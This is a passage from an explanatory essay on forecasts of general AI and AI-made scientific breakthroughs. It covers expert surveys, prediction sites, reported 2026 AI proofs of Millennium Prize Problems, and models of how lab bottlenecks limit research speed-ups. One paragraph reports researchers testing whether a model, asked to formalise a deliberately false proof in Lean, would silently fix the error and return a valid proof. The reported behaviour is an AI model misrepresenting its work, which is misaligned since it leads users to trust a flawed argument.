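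The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, so the answer is a probability. The definition is still in some doubt, because a footnote on the Forecasting Research Institute's page describes AGI differently, as AI that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That definition is stricter about the level of skill but looser about the range of occupations. Panellists probably used the fuller definition in the main text, but a reader who saw only the footnote would think the 2050 date referred to a different event.

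### Who answers

For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left the 1,580 respondents in the table. Because so few people replied, the results could be badly off if those who replied think differently from those who did not.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly discusses the 2023 round, defends the method. That round had a response rate of 15%, while surveys sent to so many people tend to get about 10% and a comparable survey of AI researchers got 4%. AI Impacts pays respondents to get more replies, and its 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people had less chance to accept or decline because of their views on AI risk. AI Impacts concedes that AI safety researchers are probably still more likely than others to take part. But only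 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how far they could have shifted the result.

The known biases push the published date in different directions. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest and were less likely to answer, so a representative sample would have given a somewhat earlier date. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because these companies publish less and less at the venues where the survey gets its names. If company researchers expect AI sooner than university researchers do, this also makes the published date too late.

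A more recent but much weaker poll had very different results. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had written or contributed to AI papers. According to the Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and another 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it could not be built. The middle respondent therefore expected AGI between about 2029 and 2031.

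The definition explains much of this. Cybernews asked about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. The system did not have to do every job, beat the best professionals or cost less than they do. A researcher could reasonably say that such AI exists and still give HLMI a date in the 2040s. The survey also can't support claims about the whole profession, because its sample is too small and Cybernews says too little about how it found respondents.

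Just over half of the respondents, 52.4%, thought that AGI would require a fundamental discovery, yet 66% thought it existed already or would arrive within five years. At least 18% must have held both views. An early date therefore doesn't always imply a belief that current methods are enough, since some respondents may expect somebody to find the missing idea soon.

### Prediction sites and company leaders

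Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets centre on the 2030s, earlier than the AI Impacts survey and about two decades earlier than the unconditional reading of LEAP. These forecasts come from people who choose to take part. Anyone can answer on Metaculus, a website where mostly volunteer forecasters publish probabilities and are scored for accuracy. People who expect AI to develop quickly are probably more inclined to spend time on such questions.

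Metaculus also needs criteria that a moderator can apply. Its main question on the first general AI system requires a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test against expert judges, assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, and do very well on a broad exam of academic knowledge and a set of programming problems. The model car makes the question harder than most definitions of AGI because it requires a capable robot, so an AI that made discoveries in mathematics could still fail. In other respects the question is much easier, since nothing in it involves choosing a research problem or finding an answer that the examiner does not already have. An AI could therefore meet all of the conditions without being able to make a scientific discovery.

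Leaders of AI companies give still earlier dates. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of forecasts in LEAP fall far short of the imminent superintelligence these leaders warn about. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, said in a company podcast in December 2025 that there was an even chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning AI that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He expects AI capable of exceptional achievements, such as a new theory in physics, some years later. Demis Hassabis, also a co-founder and the company's chief executive, gave even odds in January 2026 that AI would have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade.

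Legg's 2028 and the panel's 2057 conflict less than they appear to, because they refer to different milestones. An AI that matches a typical person would not outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every desk job, and it might take more years to become cheap enough and to convince half of a panel. Differences in wording are unlikely to explain most of the nearly three decades between Hassabis's date and the panel's, because his definition is also demanding. He counts scientific creativity among the abilities that AI still lacks, and has suggested asking whether an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 could arrive at general relativity as Einstein did.

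Company leaders have information that survey respondents lack. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic was clear only when it included unreleased models, so people who had seen those models could reasonably have shortened their forecasts before outsiders did. Company leaders also have to raise enormous sums for data centres and recruit researchers, and the belief that AGI is close helps with both.

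These interests are a reason for caution, but they don't refute the forecasts. Legg has given a date near 2028 for more than a decade, since long before such sums were at stake, so money is a poor explanation for his view. University researchers aren't neutral either, since some have built careers on methods that the large companies have left behind. It would help most if company leaders answered the same questions as everyone else, with the same definitions and a full set of probabilities. Readers can't tell from a single year with even odds how much chance Hassabis gives to the 2040s, or whether he gives any to the 2060s.

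## How do forecasts of AI-made scientific breakthroughs compare with what has happened?

Surveys and forecasting panels have also predicted when AI will make specific discoveries. One of these milestones is settling a Millennium Prize Problem, which OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had done. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, has offered $1 million for each of the seven problems since 2000, and mathematicians had settled only one before OpenAI's announcement.

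### Three questions about famous problems

In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). That is 12 years later than the survey's date for HLMI, which covers every task. Both dates could be right, since a machine could outdo every mathematician and still fail at a problem none of them can solve. But the dates suggest that researchers saw such a proof as one of the last things AI would achieve.

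The LEAP panel's 2025 question was easier to satisfy, because AI working under a human mathematician could count. Experts gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assist in solving one by 2030, and 60% by 2040.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) sets the strictest conditions. The AI must settle a Millennium Prize Problem on its own and "have its proof or disproof published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal". In June 2026 the median forecast was December 2035, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Only 17 people had answered, and the forecast date depends partly on how long peer review takes.

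Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in benchmarks, and problems that need a new idea.

### What OpenAI claims to have proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. The prize question is whether a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in finite time. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, tends to smooth out a flow, but for about 90 years nobody could determine whether it always prevents singularities.

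The Clay Mathematics Institute poses the problem as four statements, A to D. Under A and B, the flow would always stay smooth, while under C and D it could break down. C and D also allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove statements C and D of the prize problem. It describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as its core shrinks, while the total energy stays finite. The difficulty was to do this without putting in an infinite force by hand. The acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms must all become enormous inside the vortex, yet cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force. According to the proof paper, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, this is possible at every positive viscosity, starting from a fluid at rest.

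The claim is narrower than many headlines suggested. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) point out that most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version in which no outside force acts on the fluid. That version was still open in September, when *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) set out conditions that an automated search for an unforced singularity would have to meet.

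### How much did the agents do by themselves?

On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize Problems, and they decided to try all six open problems with an unreleased model they had been training since late August. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

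The researchers gave different versions of each problem to separate groups of AI agents. They also set some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler problem for about 50 hours and found a singularity that needs no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium Prize Problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them on.

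The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It reached a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then it had produced roughly 130 billion tokens of text. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the argument into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step.

By OpenAI's account, the agents worked out the mathematics, while people picked the problems, decided when to concentrate on one of them and arranged for the groups to share ideas. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. On this evidence, the AI was far from choosing and running its own research programme.

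A dispute over credit makes the human contribution harder to measure. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year collaborating privately on related problems, using both Claude and Codex. They built on a method by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge published proofs that the Euler equations and two related systems can develop singularities under a smooth force. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and then concentrated on outside forces, a part of the prize problem that Scientific American describes as often ignored.

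OpenAI agrees that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before publication. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Outsiders can't settle whether the pair's work helped the AI. This matters for forecasting because choosing a promising approach is a large part of research, and a hint from people would mean the AI did less of that work itself. OpenAI's agents had all four statements from the start, so they didn't need a hint to consider an outside force. The rumour could still have influenced the researchers' decision to put so many agents on the problem.

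A smaller result from August, on the Riemann hypothesis, is better evidence of independence. The hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, is that the "non-trivial zeros" of a particular function all lie on one line. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left every mathematical choice to the model. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of about 42%. It came up with more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. Mathematicians then condensed the argument, and another proof by a different method later gave the same figure.

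### What has been checked?

A proof that passes in Lean shows that the theorem written in the code is true, but people must still check that the code states the theorem they intended to prove. In late September, Gusev and Bernal Neira reported that independent review of OpenAI's 166-page paper, including this check, was incomplete. The first two follow-up papers by other researchers took the construction as given. In late October, Todd wrote that formal validation could take several years.

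The most detailed published objection, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), finds that the paper and the code contain different arguments, which means the computer has not checked the one in the paper. At one step, the paper claims to control a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the code needs five. At another, the code proves a different bound by a different method.

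To show how this can happen, Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked for a Lean version. The model silently corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof, which a careless user could have taken as confirmation of the original proof. The researchers take no position on whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Their objection is a reason to referee the paper properly, but it barely weakens the claim that AI found a proof.

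The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published on 11 September, said that the problem "has apparently been settled" and described the institute's evaluation process as "deliberately unhurried". According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. None of the 2026 proofs can therefore win a prize before late 2028. OpenAI says it will not claim one.

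### The Riemann hypothesis and the 722 manuscripts

By December, the best-checked result was a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had developed with Claude and released on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, then accepted the proof.

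Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude supplied key steps, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me" near the end. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that he does not yet fully understand the proof. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98% or 99% certain that it was correct, but added that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true.

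On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes singularity with no outside force. This would settle the version of the problem most people have in mind. But the proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, and nobody outside the team had reported checking it.

IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, as of December, no journal had published a complete, readable account of the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

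On 6 October OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 mathematical manuscripts from the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors. One manuscript claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is also a Millennium Prize Problem, but The Next Web reported that this proof had not gone through the usual procedure.

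Todd describes the October results as solving hundreds of important open problems. That is probably too generous until mathematicians have read more of the manuscripts, because any of them may prove something minor, repeat a known result or contain a mistake. But even if a third turned out to be worthless, about 480 would remain.

### How the forecasts did

| Forecast | What has to happen | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
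|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI solves a long-unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Median of about 2054 | Apparently met |
| LEAP, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially assists | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Met, if the certified Riemann proof stands |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | AI does so independently, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | 26.5% before 2030, median of December 2035 | Not met |

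The LEAP question is the clearest case, because Claude's part in the Riemann proof was substantial by any reasonable standard. The AI Impacts milestone came about 28 years before its median date. The Metaculus question could easily stay open for years, although an answer before 2030 would hardly surprise its forecasters. The timing depends on when journals publish as well as on when AI can do the work, and forecasters may disagree about whether any of the 2026 systems operated independently.

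These misses do not prove that the forecasters reasoned badly. An event with a probability of 7% should happen about one time in fourteen, and a median of 2054 allows some chance of an early surprise. But most of these forecasters missed in the same direction, as did OpenAI's researchers, who had access to the model.

### Why mathematics can run ahead of other sciences

In mathematics, it is unusually easy to test reliably whether an idea works. Suppose AI agents produce 10,000 candidate solutions to a problem and one in a thousand is right. A perfect checker would reject the 9,990 wrong ones and leave ten correct solutions, so the agents can succeed even if they are almost always wrong.

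Now suppose each candidate is a hypothesis in biology, and the only test is an experiment that takes a month and wrongly confirms 1% of false hypotheses. A laboratory that can run 100 experiments at once needs more than eight years to test them all. It ends up with the ten true hypotheses and about 100 false ones, so a "confirmed" result has about a one-in-eleven chance of being true. A second round would remove nearly all of the false ones, but the main obstacle is the eight years spent on the first. To be useful under these conditions, AI needs much better judgement about which ideas to test.

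This checking, which also lets models learn from their own attempts, became easy only recently. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, recalls that writing proofs a machine could verify used to be excruciatingly tedious. AI now does most of this writing, so progress in AI has removed a bottleneck that had limited AI in mathematics.

Lean doesn't remove the need for human review. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of commercially available agents a field to work in, access to the literature and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents produced more than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. But the output consisted of notes, paper drafts and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. In a sixth area, where progress required a laboratory,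 the agents could only propose experiments, which nobody had yet run.

### Has anything similar happened in experimental science?

The closest candidate for an AI-made breakthrough in 2026 is disputed. On 23 September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If the group is right, Claude may have contributed to the discovery, but it started from results that people had obtained in a laboratory. The Navier–Stokes dispute is also about who supplied the starting point, but a computer can check that theorem regardless of who thought of it first, while a claim about an enzyme depends on experiments.

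In a randomised trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory, access to AI made no significant difference to the main outcome for novices. The trial is weak evidence about the present because it used models from mid-2025, and no comparable result exists for the models of 2026. It also tested whether advice from AI could make up for a beginner's lack of practical skill, not whether AI can plan research for experienced scientists or for robots. Still, the result suggests that knowing what to do in a laboratory is often not enough to get it done.

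The best-known target for AI in experimental science is further away. The Nobel Turing Challenge, proposed by the Japanese systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano, aims to build an AI scientist by 2050 that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize largely by itself. "Turing" refers to a second aim, that other scientists should be unable to tell its work from that of a leading human researcher. The 2050 date is a goal rather than a forecast, so it can't be compared directly with the survey medians. But the challenge covers much more of science than a Millennium Prize Problem does, because the AI would have to choose its own questions and answer them through experiments.

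The 2026 proofs partly meet that standard. Their results are new, outsiders can check them, and some are of the highest importance. But people had posed the questions long before, as Riemann did with his hypothesis in 1859.

### Should the mathematical results move a forecast for general AI?

AI's early success in mathematics should move the forecast for general AI earlier, but by much less than the 28 years by which the AI Impacts median missed. Researchers in that survey expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, to arrive before AI solved a famous mathematical problem. If AI had simply advanced faster than they expected, in the order they expected, HLMI would already exist. It doesn't, so much of the error must have been specific to mathematics, which turned out to be easier for AI, compared with other work,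 than researchers had thought.

A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that general AI will arrive by 2040. She also thinks that AI would have had a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2026 if general AI is that close, and 4% if it is not. After the event, her probability for 2040 should rise from 50% to 71%:

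0.5 × 0.10 ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.71

If she regards mathematics as a nearly separate skill, she might instead have given the early proof a 10% chance in the first case and 8% in the second. Her probability would then rise only to 56%. The numbers are invented, but they show why two reasonable people can change their forecasts by very different amounts after the same proof. Superhuman chess turned out to be similarly weak evidence.

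Mathematical research is a better guide than chess to how AI might perform in other research. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof is general-purpose, and OpenAI says its benchmark results were unprecedented in mathematics and other subjects. Its agents had to divide up a problem, keep track of partial results for days and abandon approaches that failed, as other research requires. Gusev and Bernal Neira got useful theoretical work in several fields from ordinary commercial models, which suggests that the ability extends at least to other work that can be done with text and computation.

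How much someone should revise a forecast of a late date also depends on their reasons for it. Someone who expected general AI in the 2060s because language models would never have original ideas has lost their main reason for that date. They can still make the narrower argument that AI can solve the hardest problems people set but can't find good problems for itself. The proofs required no experiments, so they are much less informative for someone who chose the same date because experiments are slow, robots are clumsy and biological data are noisy. For PASTA, which includes laboratory science, these practical obstacles now account for a larger share of the remaining uncertainty.

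## How long would breakthroughs take once the AI exists?

Slow experiments may delay the arrival of AI that can do laboratory science, and they would also delay its discoveries once it had arrived.

The length of this second delay depends on the kind of work. The durations in the table come from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has worked in biology and neuroscience.

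| Part of the work | What takes the time | What more intelligence can change |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, from choosing a question to analysing data | The speed and number of researchers | Nearly everything |
| Physical experiments | Cells need days or weeks, animals months or longer | Fewer, better experiments, and more of them at once |
| Building equipment | Manufacturing, construction and testing | Better designs and fewer failed prototypes |
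| Trials in people | Effects take years to appear, sometimes decades | Stronger treatments, which need smaller trials, and earlier signs of success |
| Approval | Legal requirements and official review | Preparation of the evidence, but not the law |

### The bottleneck formula

As in AI research, the work that AI can't speed up limits the overall gain:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the project's time spent on work that AI accelerates, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

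A drug programme might last ten years, with four years of research and design followed by six years of trials and approval. If AI made the research and design ten times faster, that stage would take about five months and the whole programme 6.4 years, an overall speed-up of about 1.56 times. Making the same work a hundred times faster would save only about four more months, while cutting trials and approval from six years to four would save two years. Even a tenfold speed-up is optimistic, because research and design includes waiting for experiments on cells and animals.

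In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones applies the same idea to research spending. About a third of it goes on machines, buildings and materials instead of staff. If everything in that third became infinitely productive, the formula would give a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25 because laboratories could move the money they saved to the tasks that remained slow. If AI can improve only half of that third, the gain falls to 1.44. Moving money helps when more technicians can run more experiments, but it doesn't shorten an experiment that has to wait for mice to age.

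Larger gains require AI to take over work that people do now. Jones calculates that, even with infinitely productive machines, progress could be at most four times as fast if AI took over a quarter of researchers' tasks, and 225 times as fast if it took over nine tenths. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over about half. PASTA, which takes over essentially all of them, would easily exceed that. But these limits assume that equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges also becomes infinitely productive, so the true limits are lower, especially in fields that depend on experiments. The strength of the bottlenecks is also uncertain, because Jones takes it from an earlier study of hundreds of fields that compared teams of people, not machines.

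AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how much more AI can speed up a task than the project it belongs to. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Demis Hassabis describing it as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". Jones counts it among the huge gains on narrow tasks that do little by themselves to speed up work on the wider problem, in this case drug design.

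### Amodei's century in ten years

Amodei expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, counted from when "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can control laboratory robots and tell people which experiments to run.

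He starts from the claim that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks better researchers could find them at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on luck or long experiments. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

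These are reasonable grounds for thinking biology is short of good ideas, but they don't establish a factor of ten. Success brings researchers money and better laboratories, which could explain some of their repeated discoveries. A missed opportunity is also easier to recognise afterwards than to pick out from thousands of others at the time.

Amodei lists five things that would still limit very intelligent AI:

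- The outside world has its own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people restrict what anyone can do.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these over time, for instance by replacing some animal experiments with tests on cells or helping to build a larger particle accelerator. But he is very sceptical that it could make a century of progress in one year, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time.

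### How many rounds of research, and how long is each?

The speed-up of 1.56 in the drug example doesn't rule out the tenfold speed-up Amodei predicts. The formula gives the length of one project, but he is predicting the output of a whole field, which can also grow by running more projects at once.

Suppose laboratories start ten drug programmes a year and each takes ten years, so ten finish every year. AI then allows them to start 100 a year, each lasting 6.4 years. Over the next ten years, the 100 older programmes and 360 of the new ones finish. Those 460 programmes would previously have taken 46 years, which is close to the low end of Amodei's range, although no trial has become shorter. This requires ten times as many laboratories, patients and trial sites.

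The result changes if each generation of drugs depends on lessons from trials of the previous one. A century contains ten successive rounds of ten years. If each round took 6.4 years, all ten would take 64 years, however many programmes ran in parallel. To fit them into a decade, each round would have to take one year.

Amodei thinks drugs that work very well could take about a year. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and measuring such a small benefit against the side effects takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he believes two months would have been enough. But a pandemic is an unusually favourable case, because enough people catch the disease within months to show whether a vaccine works. In a trial of a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's, researchers may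 have to wait years for the disease to appear in the comparison group.

Better predictions could also reduce the number of failures. Suppose one candidate drug in ten succeeds and a company tests candidates one at a time, for six years each. The average wait for a success is 60 years. If AI raises the success rate to one in two, the average wait falls to 12 years. Testing ten of the original candidates at once would give a 65% chance of at least one success after six years, but it would need far more patients.

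Protein design offers some evidence that such improvements are possible. Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, reports that AI raised by orders of magnitude the share of designed proteins that bind to their chosen target in laboratory tests. He also mentions simulated breakthroughs that did not hold up in reality. Binding to a target is much simpler than being safe and effective in a human body, so these gains may not carry over to clinical trials.

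Ageing is the hardest case because it takes decades. Amodei hopes for reliable biological markers that would show early whether a treatment was slowing it. Researchers would still need long studies to confirm that the markers predicted longer and healthier lives. His ten-year estimate is therefore most plausible for laboratory tools and for treatments with large, quick effects. For prevention and ageing, it depends on trials becoming much shorter, which an AI's faster thinking does not guarantee.

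### What if ideas are getting harder to find?

Research has faced another kind of slowdown for decades. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort had risen substantially across a range of industries, products and firms while research productivity had fallen sharply. Doubling computer chip density, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

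AI could supply the extra researchers, but a single increase in their number would produce only a temporary burst of progress. If chip density doubled every two years for about 45 years, the 18-fold increase in research means that each doubling needed about 14% more research than the last. If AI then made the research workforce ten times larger and it stayed that size, the next doubling would take about ten weeks instead of two years, but each one after that would take 14% longer than the one before. After 18 doublings and about 13 years, the pace would be back to one every two years and still slowing. Those 18 doublings would have taken 36 years at the old pace. The calculation ignores physical limits on chips and any wait for new factories.

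The burst would last longer if the number of AIs doing research kept growing, which would happen if AI also improved its own software or earned the money for more computers. Amodei's compressed century would need at least this much labour. Later discoveries take more work, so ten times today's research effort for ten years would achieve less than a century in which the number of human researchers kept rising. Millions of AI copies working at ten or more times human speed could plausibly do the thinking, but they would not be enough if later discoveries also need larger machines and longer studies.

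Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether "harder to find" is the right description of ideas, since Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by proportional growth. A doubling of chip density now adds vastly more transistors than one in the 1970s did. Anyone estimating the date of a particular discovery should be careful with either measure, because a discovery such as a cure for a disease can't be expressed as a percentage.

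### Adoption, institutions and too many papers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect the delays to come largely from people and institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* they distinguish between AI methods, the applications built on them and the adoption of those applications. Each moves at its own pace, and they expect the largest effects on the economy and society to take decades. Two of their examples, given in the magazine Prospect, are AI systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which have often failed in real hospitals, and self-driving cars, which have taken far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise.

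*AI as Normal Technology* also cites a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accuses the paper of choosing measures that make adoption look slow. The figures are also old. OpenAI's researchers already rely heavily on agents, so adoption can be fast where the users build the technology themselves.

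Slow adoption would delay the benefits of a discovery more than the discovery itself, since one laboratory can find a new antibiotic while others still work in the old way. However, Narayanan argues in a slide presentation that adoption also limits innovation, because AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If so, AI may need years of use in real laboratories before it becomes good at running them. This is mainly a reason to expect capable AI later, because an AI that could do all the work of research would have finished most of that learning.

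In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could slow scientific discovery. The number of published papers rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet progress was constant or slowing by the measures they review. For example, 90% of the papers behind the 1970 Nobel Prizes were less than 20 years old, compared with 50% in 2015. They concede that every such measure is flawed, and a prize can also come late because a committee is slow to recognise a discovery.

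They doubt that science has run out of easy discoveries, since new fields keep opening up. One of their explanations is that scientists can read only so many papers, so unusual ideas get lost when there are too many. Producing papers faster would then do little to speed up science, because the delay is in reading them. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran into this problem when they tried to review their agents' output.

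Kapoor and Narayanan have stronger evidence on existing tools. Their *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025), a letter to two American senators, counts more than 600 papers in 30 fields with errors in their use of machine learning. It also cites a study by Hao and colleagues, which found that researchers who used AI published 67% more papers, but that their work shifted towards problems with plenty of data and away from new questions. AI may not have caused the whole difference in output, because more productive researchers may have been quicker to adopt it.

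Most of this concerns people using AI to do more of what they already did. Amodei is describing AI that does the research itself, and one reader of *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a repost of the essay, called its framing misleading. AI that could do all the work of science could also read every paper, look for errors and repeat the analyses. Work would still move at human speed wherever people insisted on understanding a result before they accepted it, which is a sensible requirement for a new medicine.

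### One arrival date, several discovery dates

The table applies the bottleneck formula to three hypothetical projects, each starting when capable AI arrives. AI makes the thinking ten times faster in all three. Without AI, the proof needs five years of thinking, the drug needs the ten-year programme described earlier, and the accelerator needs four years of design followed by 16 of construction and measurement.

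| Project | Time without AI | Time with AI | Finished if AI arrives at the start of 2035 | Finished if AI arrives at the start of 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | 5 years | 6 months | 2035 | 2060 |
| New drug | 10 years | 6.4 years | 2041 | 2066 |
| Particle accelerator and its first results | 20 years | 16.4 years | 2051 | 2076 |

The same AI therefore produces results up to 16 years apart. If AI and robots also halved the time for trials, approval, construction and measurement, the drug would take 3.4 years and the accelerator 8.4, so an AI that arrived in 2035 would produce results in 2038 and 2043. Without that speedup, if the first drug failed at the end of its trials and the company had to start again, a successful drug would arrive in 2047 instead of 2041.

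Mathematical breakthroughs can even come before general AI, as the proofs of 2026 did. A forecast of general AI in the 2060s is therefore compatible with major mathematical discoveries now and with medicines that don't appear until the 2070s.

Forecasters who expect AI very soon still spread its results over decades. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) expected AI to surpass people at almost all intellectual work within a handful of years. They gave a 40% chance that it would outperform most mathematicians in every area of mathematical research by the end of 2028. Provided humanity survives, they gave a 75% chance of a therapy that substantially slows or reverses ageing before 2040. They also gave an 80% chance that it would be possible by 2050 to return atmospheric carbon dioxide to pre-industrial levels at low cost. These are probabilities for fixed deadlines, not median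 dates, so they only roughly indicate the delays the two expect.

The ageing forecast also depends on its test being quick to run. A therapy would qualify if it lowered the average biological age of at least 100 people by ten years, as measured by a set of biological markers, improved at least two age-related functions by 25% and caused no severe side effects. A trial could show this within a few years. If the test instead required evidence that people lived longer, a trial begun in 2039 might still have no result in the 2060s.

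## What would have to be true for arrival in the 2060s or later?

A medicine designed by AI could appear in the 2060s even if the AI had existed for decades. A late date for the AI itself needs more explanation, because compute and time horizons point to dates much closer to 2030 if they keep growing at recent rates. Yet the LEAP panel of experts gave a 25% chance that AGI would come after 2065, even assuming that it comes this century. For AGI to arrive that late, the trends would have to slow sharply or leave out something a scientist needs, or people would have to hold AI back deliberately. Another argument for a late date is based on seventy years of failure to build general AI, rather than on the trends.

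### Will compute keep growing?

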